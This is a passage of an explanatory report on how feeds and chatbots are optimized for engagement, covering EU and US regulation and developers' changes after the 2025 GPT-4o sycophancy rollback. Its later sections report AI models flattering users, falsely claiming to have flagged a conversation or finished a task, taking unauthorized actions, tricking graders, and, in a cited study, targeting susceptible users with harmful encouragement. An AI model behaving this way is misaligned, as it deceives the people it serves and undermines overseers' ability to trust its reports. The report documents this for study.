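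Viewing time is also useful. Swiping away after one second is a form of feedback, and most people give no other feedback on most videos. Without viewing time, TikTok would depend more on likes, comments and follows, which come from its more active users and are also forms of engagement. The Commission's description of the problem includes likes as well as viewing.

Explicit preferences have another weakness. Someone with an eating disorder may follow weight-loss accounts and ask for more of their videos, and a ranking based entirely on those requests would still lead to a rabbit hole. Capping the number of similar videos in a session would prevent this whatever signals the ranking used, but someone would have to decide which themes need a cap and how low to set it.

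The ban on viewing time might also not cover TikTok's launch decisions. The company could drop the signal from its ranking formula and still launch whichever versions of the new formula raise total time on the app. The changes described in November concern the signals behind recommendations, controls and testing. To close the gap, the Commission would also have to find out which metrics TikTok uses to judge its tests.

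### How much the Act has achieved

There is no public evidence that a platform has changed what its feed optimizes because of the Act. Platforms have had to offer feeds without profiling, and the Commission credits the Act with more transparency, better protection for minors and more ways to opt out of personalized advertising. Weller thought it was still somewhat unclear whether the rules had produced good results.

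Slow enforcement is part of the problem. The Commission issued the rabbit-hole findings more than two and a half years after opening the TikTok investigation, and Isola told Stokel-Walker that earlier cases took another year or more after that stage. A team at TikTok can test and launch a new ranking in two weeks, so by the time of a final decision, the company may be running a very different algorithm from the one the officials examined.

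Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, attributes the delay to the design of the law. Regulators start from reports written by the platforms and must then prove them inadequate without clear standards to judge them by. Dittmer, who draws on research by Amnesty International, wants binding design rules and a duty on companies to prove with specific evidence that they comply.

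The broad wording also has advantages. A law that banned particular features in 2022 could have failed to cover their replacements, whereas "systemic risk" covers any design that causes harm. The risk reports have gaps, but they also create a record. TikTok identified some of the problems in its own assessments, so it would have trouble claiming that nobody could have foreseen them. Officials said they "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm" for their testing, which suggests that a regulator can challenge a ranking based on its effects even if the formula stays secret.

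In September 2026, the Commission proposed a KIDS Act with a more specific rule, which would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials said the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this provision. Its effect would depend heavily on the word "solely". In the two-post example, a platform that added predicted survey approval with a weight of 0.1 would no longer rely solely on engagement, but that weight is too small to rank the guide above the quarrel.

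## Disclosure of metrics and limits on feeds outside the European Union

US states have tried to change feeds by making companies publish what they optimize, banning personalized feeds for minors, and asking courts to order design changes. The First Amendment to the US Constitution constrains all three approaches because it limits the government's power to restrict or compel speech.

### Minnesota's disclosure law

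EU law makes platforms name their main ranking criteria. A Minnesota law passed in 2024 demands much more. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025), a platform must post on its website:

- how it assesses the quality of content and users' expressed preferences, and how much these assessments count relative to other ranking signals
- how much people post, comment, share and use the platform, at eight points from the 10th to the 99.9th percentile of account holders
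- how many notifications it sends to users at the same eight points, including hourly figures for the night
- how it limits the number of times an account can message, invite or otherwise interact with others
- every product experiment on 1,000 or more users, with its effect on how much people view or engage with content that they call high or low quality, that does or doesn't match their stated preferences, or that breaks the platform's rules

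The experiment results would be the most valuable part of the disclosure. If a company tested a higher weight on comments and found that people saw 4% more posts they considered low quality, it would have to publish that result even if it never launched the change. Publishing such results would correct a bias in the public evidence on survey-based ranking, most of which comes from companies describing changes they launched. But the law doesn't require companies to report effects on time spent, retention or revenue, so readers could see the harm a change did but not what the company stood to gain from it.

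The volume of results would also be a problem. Large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and the threshold of 1,000 users would exempt few of them, because a test that small can detect only effects of about 0.18 standard deviations or more. If none of 10,000 experiments had any effect on low-quality views, about 500 would show a statistically significant effect by chance. Readers would need margins of error to interpret the results, but the law doesn't explicitly require them.

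NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Snap, sued to stop the law on June 30, 2025. It argued that the law "weaponizes transparency to compel speech", as quoted in MLex's *NetChoice sues Minnesota over social media disclosure law* (2025). On its case page, NetChoice (2025) also argues that the law would expose trade secrets and impose an excessive burden by demanding global data. The trade-secret objection is stronger for ranking weights, which spammers could exploit, than for usage statistics or the results of old experiments.

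Minnesota agreed not to enforce the law against NetChoice's members until at least 2026, according to MediaPost. MPR News (2026) reported that the judge had still not ruled by late April 2026, and there seems to be no public record of a later decision. In May, the state added a requirement that platforms explain how they estimate users' ages, which takes effect in July 2027, and left the other requirements in place. The law does not seem to have led any platform to publish its experiments.

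Other attempts at disclosure have been narrower or less advanced. California's SB 976, a 2024 law mainly about feeds for minors, would have made companies publish how many minors use their services, but a federal district court blocked that requirement (Crowell & Moring's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*). A separate Minnesota bill proposed mandatory long-term holdout tests, annual disclosures and independent audits (track.mn's *HF3980*). Long-term holdout results would fill a gap in the existing law, since a two-week experiment would satisfy it as well as a two-year one.

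### What weights reveal without data

Meta also voluntarily publishes system cards, which describe in plain language what each of its ranking systems considers and predicts but don't give the weights. Davila (2026), in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, a federal court ruling on SB 976, names three of the predictions behind Meta's ranking, p(like), p(comment) and p(video completion), but doesn't give their weights either.

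X publishes its weights, so outsiders can see that a predicted reply counts ten times as much as a predicted like, and can notice when X changes the ratio. They can't tell which has more influence on the feed, because that depends on how much each prediction varies between posts. A prediction that is the same for every post doesn't affect their order.

The table combines three of X's weights from August 2026 with invented predictions for two users. The typical difference is the usual gap between two posts' predicted probabilities. Multiplying it by the weight gives its effect on the score.

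| Action | Weight | Typical difference, user A | Effect on score, user A | Typical difference, user B | Effect on score, user B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.050 |
| Share by copied link | 20 | 0.0002 | 0.004 | 0.0002 | 0.004 |

The same weights are used to rank both users' feeds, but user A's feed mostly follows predicted likes and user B's mostly follows predicted replies. The action with the largest weight has the least effect on both feeds. An outsider would need the predictions to find out which user is more typical, and these come from models trained on private data.

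An outsider also can't learn from the weights which posts were available to rank, whether people were better off with the result, or what X found when it tested other weights. The code may not match what users get, either. For example, the final setting that turns on X's rule against fishing for replies is not public. Minnesota's law would reveal only part of the formula, but it would show what happened when a company changed it.

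### What counts as an addictive feed

Four state laws restrict feeds for minors.

| Law | Ages | What it restricts | Start | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 976 | Under 18 | Personalized feeds without parental consent | Already enforceable; age checks from January 1, 2027 | On appeal |
| California AB 1709 | Under 16 | "Addictive" features, including recommendations, autoplay and infinite scroll | January 2027 | Three lawsuits filed in November 2026 |
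| New York SAFE for Kids Act | Under 18 | Personalized feeds and nighttime notifications without parental consent | January 25, 2027 | Final rules issued July 28, 2026 |
| Minnesota Chapter 111 | 15 and under | Personalized feeds, autoplay, infinite scroll, many notifications, reaction counts on the child's own posts | July 1, 2027 | Signed May 26, 2026 |

Under SB 976, a feed is addictive if it chooses or orders the posts a user sees based even partly on data about the user or their device. The law makes exceptions for posts or creators the user has expressly asked for, some search results, private messages, and the next item in a creator's series if it doesn't play automatically. If a parent consents to a personalized feed, the child gets one hour of it a day unless the parent changes the limit.

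New York's SAFE for Kids Act applies to services that get at least 20% of their user traffic interactions from personalized feeds, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Becomes First State to Restrict Addictive Social Media Features* (2026). The final rules also set standards for checking ages and obtaining parents' consent (Inside Privacy, *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*). Platforms can verify that someone is an adult with an identity document, a photo or video, or a cross-check of an email address and phone number (PoliticsNY, *Hochul and AG James announce final rules for legislation restricting social media*, 2026). Under the rules as first proposed, minors without parental consent would see only posts from accounts they follow (AM 920 The Answer, *New York's ban on addictive social media feeds for kids takes shape*).

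These definitions depend mainly on whether a feed is personalized, not on what it optimizes. The table applies SB 976's wording to several rankings.

| Ranking | Addictive feed under SB 976? |
|---|---|
| By the chance that this user will comment | Yes |
| By this user's predicted answer to "Was this worth your time?" | Yes |
| By total comments from all users | Probably not |
| By approval from both political sides, with the same score for every reader | Probably not |
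| Followed accounts, newest first | No |

As with the EU's feeds without profiling, a platform could therefore still rank a teenager's feed by total comments, but it would need a parent's consent to use predicted survey answers to improve the feed. A practical advantage of this definition is that an inspector can check whether a feed uses personal data far more easily than whether it serves a child's interests.

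Minnesota's approach to age differs from New York's. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138*, a platform estimates age from data it already has. Once a new user has spent 25 hours on the platform within six months, the platform has 14 days to estimate their age. It must treat the user as a child unless it is at least 80% confident that they are 16 or older. After 50 hours, the required confidence rises to 90%.

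Teenagers on TikTok averaged 107 minutes a day after the app introduced its time prompt. At that rate, a 13-year-old who gives a false birth date would reach 25 hours of use in two weeks. The estimate can take another 14 days, so the child could have an ordinary feed for a month. Adults can also lose their accounts. If the software is only 75% sure that a new user is over 15, the platform must close the account, even if the user is 30, unless the user successfully disputes the estimate or a parent consents.

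### Whether choosing a metric is speech

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's decisions to remove or demote content it disapproves of as protected expression. The Court left open whether that protection extends to feeds that respond only to users' behavior. SB 976 has become the main test of that question.

NetChoice challenged SB 976 first. In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, left the feed restrictions in place in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025). But it blocked a provision that let parents turn off like counts, reasoning that the state could have encouraged voluntary filters instead (EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation*). Minnesota's ban on reaction counts could face a similar objection, although the Ninth Circuit's rulings don't bind courts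 there.

Meta, Google and TikTok then brought their own cases. They argued that their feeds express a message, roughly that the user will find these posts interesting, and that employees make the important choices, including the choice to maximize engagement. On August 5, 2026, Judge Edward Davila rejected both arguments and refused to suspend the feed restrictions.

Davila compared a personalized feed to a mirror. A platform that bans hate speech expresses a judgment about it, but a platform that shows someone cat videos has only predicted that this person will watch them. On this view, choosing engagement as the goal is not an editorial judgment, because the company leaves the selection of content to the algorithm.

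The argument relies on separating moderation from personalization, and Davila found that the companies' systems do the two in distinct steps. But they can overlap, as when Facebook demotes clickbait or YouTube demotes borderline videos. Davila held that adding some moderation doesn't make a whole feed expressive, but a feed that gave heavy weight to the company's own view of quality would be a harder case.

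If courts continue to accept this reasoning, feeds ranked only by engagement will have the weakest constitutional protection. This helps states that want to ban such feeds for minors. It gives much less support to a law requiring platforms to use bridging or promote reliable news, because the state would then be replacing the company's judgments about content with its own.

The ruling is preliminary, and Davila noted that further evidence could change the outcome. Later in August, the judge declined to block the law during the companies' appeal (MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026)). In September, the companies asked the Ninth Circuit to intervene (MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026)). California responded in early October (MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026)), and the appeal seems to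 be undecided.

The same three companies sued over AB 1709 on November 4. Meta argues that the law would make the state "the editor, curator, and controller of online speech" (quoted in Lecher, 2026, *California's new teen social media law challenged in court*). *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge*, by the privacy group EPIC, describes the lawsuits as mostly a repeat of the case Davila rejected, in which EPIC had filed a brief supporting California. But AB 1709 also covers autoplay and infinite scroll, which the August ruling did not address. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has argued that the law is broad enough to amount to a ban on teenagers using social media. Companies could owe up to $50,000 per child for violations, and only the state can enforce the law (Rijo, 2026, *California fines platforms up to $50,000 per child served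 addictive feeds*).

Courts elsewhere have been less receptive to such limits. In December 2025, a federal judge blocked an Arkansas law against designs and algorithms that companies know can cause harm (Bloomberg Law, *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech*, 2025). In February 2026, another judge blocked Virginia's daily time limits for minors (DLA Piper, *Virginia's social media time-limit law for minors blocked*, 2026). Virginia's limits applied to whole platforms, whereas California's one-hour default applies only to personalized feeds.

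### What courts have ordered

On August 6, 2026, New Mexico judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Facebook and Instagram are a public nuisance because they are meant to "optimize engagement" and do so even when this harms teenagers (MediaPost's *Judge Fines Meta $567M For Creating 'Nuisance'*). The ruling faults the metric itself unusually directly, but the judge did not order Meta to change it.

New Mexico had asked for changes to Meta's algorithms, but Judge Biedscheid called the state's proposals "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable" (PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico*). The judge also concluded that ordering changes to ranking would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. For similar reasons, the judge left autoplay and infinite scroll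 in place, because they directly affect how content appears (Pixel Envy's *Judge Orders Meta to Create $567M Abatement Fund for Child Harms*).

Instead, the judge ordered Meta to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month on the two apps combined, restrict notifications and display warnings. That averages about three hours a day, but a teenager could spend six hours a day on the apps for half the month. Huamani and Schuettler (2026) report in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* that the measures apply only in New Mexico, that Meta has no deadline to introduce them, and that it plans to appeal.

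Biedscheid and Davila reached different conclusions about ranking in the same week, but they were considering different demands. SB 976 bars companies from using a certain kind of data for certain users, which is specific enough to enforce. New Mexico wanted a court to supervise how Meta designs its algorithms. Granting a request for a better objective would require a way to measure whether Meta had adopted one, which companies themselves have struggled to find.

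A settlement can avoid the constitutional question, because the company agrees to the changes. ABC News' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that Meta agreed to change both apps in its August settlement with the states. Teenagers will have an option to turn off Instagram's algorithm, and like counts will be hidden for minors, although the Ninth Circuit had blocked California from giving parents the legal power to hide them.

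### No measured effects on users yet

No one seems to have published a measurement of how any of these laws, rulings or settlements has affected users. Most of the feed restrictions start in 2027, and Meta has only begun to carry out its settlement. The experiments with chronological feeds suggest that minors will use the apps less, but the experiments tested adults, and a chronological feed is only one possible replacement.

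The age limits will let researchers learn more. In Minnesota, for example, they could compare 15-year-olds with 16-year-olds before and after July 2027, and check whether sleep, mood or total screen time changed more in the younger group. They would need to collect much of that data themselves. Even if Minnesota's disclosure law survives in court, the usage statistics it requires don't separate children from adults.

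## What chatbot developers changed after April 2025

Companies began to change how they tune chatbots before most laws on the subject took effect. The turning point came in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT flatter its users so openly that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

### How the GPT-4o update got through

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's main model at the time, and about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI, the update combined fresher data, changes to the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said each change had looked good separately, but it believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

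An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up 10% of the total reward, the honest answer scores higher, 0.77 to 0.63. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, as it does whenever ratings make up more than a third. Training then strengthens the tendency to flatter. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that optimization increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the high-scoring ones.

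Before launch, the new model's results on OpenAI's test sets looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. OpenAI's research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the launch process. The company gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' concerns and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The A/B test was a poor way to settle the disagreement because it measured whether people liked the answers, and the new reward signal had trained the model to produce answers people like.

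OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

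Such problems continued after the rollback. In May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded a user, Allan Brooks, that the fate of the world was in his hands. Adler (2025) analyzed over a million words of their conversations in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*. When Brooks wanted to report the problem, ChatGPT falsely assured him that it had flagged the conversation for human review. OpenAI's support team first told him how to change the name ChatGPT used for him, and later encouraged him to give bad answers a thumbs-down, which someone who believes a delusion is unlikely to do. Adler also found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, which suggests that the company could have detected the problem without waiting for his feedback.

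### Promises and what became of them

OpenAI promised to change how it trains models and decides whether to launch them, and it added other changes later in 2025. The table tracks the main changes through September 2026.

| Change | Announced | Put into use | Published effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give long-term satisfaction heavy weight in user feedback | Spring 2025 | OpenAI said in August 2025 that it had changed how it uses feedback, but gave no details | None |
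| Test for sycophancy before launch | May 2025 | Tests and a new reward signal for GPT-5, August 2025 | Sycophancy down 69% to 75% in early A/B tests |
| Let bad behavior block a launch, even if A/B tests look good | May 2025 | GPT-6.1 Astra withheld, September 2026 | Not applicable |
| Give hands-on testing more weight and add an optional "alpha" phase | May 2025 | Unclear | None |
| Remind users to take breaks | August 2025 | August 2025 | None |
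| Test for emotional reliance before launch | October 2025 | By November 2025 | Large gain, then smaller declines |

OpenAI committed to treating hallucination, deception, and problems with a model's reliability or personality as reasons not to launch. Until then, it had used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. This is the most important of its promises because it would have stopped the April update if OpenAI had listened to its testers.

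The promise in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* to weight long-term satisfaction heavily is harder to keep, because OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. At that rate, if it took six months to find out whether an update left people more satisfied, two more updates would already have replaced it.

### From time spent to return visits

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success, and says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for. But it also looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

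Return visits don't measure how much each visit helped the user. This is also true of feeds, but the problem may be worse for chatbots. A person who gets a clear answer to a tax question might not return for a year, while a lonely person who has come to depend on the chatbot might return every night. OpenAI did not say how much return visits count in its decisions, but its A/B tests include usage patterns, so a version that brings people back more often could have an advantage.

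OpenAI introduced break reminders the same day. After a long session, it asks users whether now is a good time for a break and offers two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". OpenAI has not published data on the reminders' effect, and similar prompts on TikTok barely reduced use.

The same announcement included a change to the answers themselves, a kind of remedy with no close equivalent in a recommender feed. If someone asks whether to break up with a partner, ChatGPT should help them think it through without deciding for them. More than 90 physicians helped write criteria for judging long conversations.

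Three days later, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and many users protested. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes how even people without delusions had formed strong bonds with the older model. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users. Some protesters may simply have preferred its style, but the protest shows that a company that asks people what they want may still end up with a model that encourages attachment.

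### Measured sycophancy and emotional reliance

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored the model's answers in realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. It then tested the model offline, on a fixed set of messages that could elicit a bad answer, and online, on a sample of its answers to real users.

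| Published | Offline test | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Sycophancy score (lower is better) | GPT-4o: 0.145 | GPT-5's fast version: 0.052 |
| October 2025 | Answers without a violation on emotional reliance | GPT-5 Instant, August version: 50.7% | October version: 97.6% |
| November 2025 | Same measure | GPT-5 Instant, October version: 98.6% | GPT-5.1 Instant: 94.5% |
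| May 2026 | Same measure, with simulated users | GPT-5.3 Instant: 99.5% | GPT-5.5 Instant: 96.3% |

In online measurements, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. These results are more informative than the offline score because they come from ordinary conversations. But OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates, so a 69% drop could mean a fall from 10% of answers to about 3%, or from 1% to 0.3%.

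The blog post *GPT-5s Are Alive* accepts that this was a large improvement in the short term, but warns that training against visible flattery may teach a model to flatter people in ways they don't notice. A grader that can't recognize subtle flattery won't penalize it in training or count it in a test. Ratings by people who hadn't helped design the grader would be a useful check, but OpenAI reported none for sycophancy.

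On October 3, 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update developed with help from more than 170 mental health experts. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a language model judged whether answers broke the company's rules on emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. The share of answers without a violation rose from 50.7% to 97.6% after the update.

That jump probably overstates the improvement. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly. If a model fails once in 100 conversations and the test consists of those failures, that model will score close to zero. Another model that fails just as often, but in different conversations, will score far better. OpenAI cautions that the error rates don't represent normal traffic.

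The same measure got worse in November 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) shows that violations on emotional reliance in the hardest cases rose from 1.4% to 5.5% of answers for the Instant model, which OpenAI had made "more conversational". Online tests also suggested an increase, though with low statistical confidence. Tests for emotional reliance were part of the launch review by then, but OpenAI released the model anyway, noting that it still did better than the August version.

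These scores can't be combined into one trend, because the same August version of GPT-5 Instant scored 50.7% in October's publication and 68.8% in November's. Offline and online results can also disagree. GPT-5.1 Thinking, a slower model that reasons before it answers, scored slightly worse than its predecessor offline but better online, with high statistical confidence. The offline conversations are typically very long and already contain bad answers from earlier models, so they show how a model behaves close to the worst case.

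Online tests have trouble detecting changes in the rate of rare failures. If one in 10,000 of the old model's answers encourages unhealthy reliance, a company that grades a million answers from each of two models would expect about 100 such answers from the old one. The company would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the new model produced about 44% more. For a product with hundreds of millions of users, a smaller increase could still affect many people.

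The newest of the three designs imitates real use more closely. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), simulated users responded to the model's messages and tried to draw out bad answers over long conversations. Violations on emotional reliance rose from 0.5% to 3.7% of the model's messages. If each message independently carried the same risk, the chance of at least one violation in a conversation with 20 model messages would rise from about 10% to 53%. OpenAI says the increase was not statistically significant and that it saw no increase online, so the test may have been too small to show whether the model was worse.

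All of these tests measure the chatbot's answers, not their effects on users. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi criticizes OpenAI's similar tests for another model because they check only for policy violations. An answer can follow every rule and still leave a lonely person more attached to the chatbot. Outsiders can't easily measure such effects. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, notes that little is known about how they behave among hundreds of millions of people, let alone how they affect users' beliefs and mental health.

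By September 2026, OpenAI was building stricter limits for minors into training. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the model should not engage in romantic roleplay with users under 18 or present itself to them as a substitute for real relationships. It should not encourage users of any age to form exclusive or dependent relationships with it. The model did better than its predecessor on tests of emotional reliance among minors, but the tests again used difficult cases, so they don't show how often problems occur in normal use.

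### Releases that OpenAI withheld

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and for telling users what work it had done, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was also more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always disclose its actions accurately. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, says OpenAI decided not to release the model, while NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) calls the decision a delay.

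This is the clearest evidence that OpenAI now lets a model's behavior block its launch. The company gave up a planned release even though the model was less "lazy" and more persistent than earlier ones. The model's faults may also have come from optimizing a proxy. In GPT-5's system card, OpenAI explains that models can learn to trick fallible graders because this earns a high reward. A model can satisfy such a grader by claiming to have finished a task when it hasn't.

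But the reported problems were unauthorized actions and misleading accounts of completed work, not flattery or emotional dependence, so the decision doesn't show that OpenAI would withhold a model because people liked it too much. There seems to be no public case in which OpenAI withheld a general-purpose model for being too agreeable. OpenAI does now run these checks earlier. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says that a model like GPT-6 Astra must pass an alignment evaluation before even employees can use it.

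In March 2026, OpenAI indefinitely postponed an erotic mode for ChatGPT, according to The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026). Staff had raised concerns about safety and mental health, and age checks made too many errors. Investors' doubts and a change in business strategy also contributed, so the decision was only partly meant to protect users from dependence.

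### How other developers approach engagement

Anthropic included its position on engagement in the constitution it published in January 2026, which it uses to train its Claude models. The constitution says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because it adds something to their lives and not out of compulsion. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as might someone who asks for code but doesn't want to learn to write it. Claude can give emotional support to people who turn to it while showing that it cares about their having other sources of support too.

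This standard is close to the reflective self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. It is more demanding than counting return visits but harder to measure, because someone has to judge what a user would endorse. The constitution describes Anthropic's aim but doesn't show how often Claude achieves it.

When Google announced Gemini 3 in November 2025, it said the model was less sycophantic but gave no rate. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has moved in the opposite direction with some of its products. In July 2025, it introduced Ani, an animated companion that rewards continued engagement by displaying more affection as the user interacts with it. In the model card for Grok 4.1, released in November 2025, xAI also reported more sycophancy than for Grok 4, although users preferred the new model in about 65% of blind comparisons.

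Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, have made their largest changes for minors. Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, after briefly imposing a daily limit that started at two hours. In January 2026, Meta announced that it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters while it worked on a new version. These restrictions are much stronger than break reminders because users can't dismiss them. But they don't change what the chatbots are optimized for with adults, and teenagers can still get around them by lying about their age if the age checks fail.

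### What advertising changes

In its August 2025 post, OpenAI argued that its interests match those of its users, because people who benefit from ChatGPT will subscribe long term. The argument is strongest for a company that relies on subscriptions, because a subscriber pays the same for 100 answers as for 200, and each answer costs the company money. Suppose an answer costs 0.2 cents and an ad next to it brings in 0.5 cents. An extra 100 answers would cost the company 20 cents for a subscriber who sees no ads, but earn it 30 cents after costs for a user who sees an ad with each answer.

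OpenAI began testing ads in the United States in February 2026, for adults on ChatGPT's free version and cheapest paid plan. It promised that ads would not influence the chatbot's answers and repeated that it does not optimize for time spent. The first promise addresses the risk that a chatbot will recommend a sponsor's product, but a company could keep that promise and still select a model because it produces longer conversations, for example by ending every answer with a question.

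Anthropic said the same month that Claude would stay ad-free, partly because advertising would create an incentive to maximize engagement. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to personalize ads and other content in most countries, which gives it a reason to want more of those conversations. This doesn't prove that ads have changed how any company trains its models. To find out, an outsider would need to see which metrics a company used to make launch decisions before and after it introduced ads.

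### Laws on companion chatbots

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, was among the first laws written for companion chatbots. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them they are talking to an AI and, by default, remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. For users of any age, operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, and from July 2027 they must report on it to the state each year. People harmed by a violation can sue.

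Because the reminders come three hours apart, a teenager who chats for two hours and 50 minutes every evening might never see one, and evidence from feeds suggests that many who do will dismiss it. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted features that give users unpredictable rewards to keep them engaged, but legislators removed that provision. The final law regulates what a chatbot must display and how it handles certain dangers, but lets the company choose what to optimize.

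Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to remind users of all ages, at least every three hours of continued use, that they are not talking to a human. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. No published study seems to have measured whether either state's reminders reduce use or dependence.

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent company, xAI and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they make money from users' engagement with companion chatbots and how they test for harm. The EU's Digital Services Act could go further, because its duty to assess and reduce systemic risks now applies to ChatGPT. But the Act covers ChatGPT only as a search engine, so it is unclear how much of that duty extends to conversations where a lonely user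 isn't searching for anything.

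## Applying feed remedies to assistants trained on user feedback

Break reminders and launch tests don't settle how a developer should use the ratings people give a chatbot. Possible answers from feeds include better survey questions, bridging and long holdouts, but engineers designed these for products that show the same items to many people.

### What private conversations change

A platform can learn from a video's first thousand viewers before recommending it to a million more. An assistant writes a new answer each time, so its developer gets at most one user's reaction to each answer and has to generalize from those reactions to answers the assistant hasn't written yet.

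Because chatbot conversations are private, they also can't be rated by a crowd. Community Notes works because people with different viewpoints rate the same note. If a chatbot tells a man that his wife is being unreasonable, she never sees the answer and can't object.

Many assistants also remember details about users and use them in later conversations. This memory can change whether an assistant tells users they are wrong, whereas a feed's personalization changes which posts they see. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models tested, by an average of 7 percentage points. The effect was weaker in long conversations, and the profiles were synthetic, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in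 LLMs* (2025) also links memory profiles to more agreement, but not in every model. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* suggests that an assistant could ignore a user's profile when the user needs a factual correction or an honest disagreement. This remedy would resemble the EU's feed without profiling. It is still an idea, and the assistant would have to recognize when to apply it.

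### Manipulation aimed at susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had a small, safety-trained language model converse with users played by other language models. After each round of conversations, they trained the assistant on the simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned it, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In a therapy setting, it learned to encourage drug use and violence when users wanted approval for them.

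The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users reward such encouragement. The assistant learned to recognize these users from their background information and behaved normally with everyone else.

| Assistant's behavior | Approval, ordinary users (98%) | Approval, susceptible users (2%) | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 60% | 20% | 59.2% |
| Encourages harm with everyone | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
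| Encourages harm only with susceptible users | 60% | 90% | 60.6% |

In an A/B test, the targeted version's overall approval is 1.4 percentage points higher. Standard tests can also fail to reveal the targeting. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks.

The experiment involved no real people, and its authors concede parts of the setup are unrealistic. But real ratings show a similar incentive. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that actual conversations with an assistant received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average when they had a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, for instance by distorting the user's judgments or actions. Ratings were lower where users showed signs of regret, which suggests some people change their minds once they see the consequences.

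### What flattery does to the people who like it

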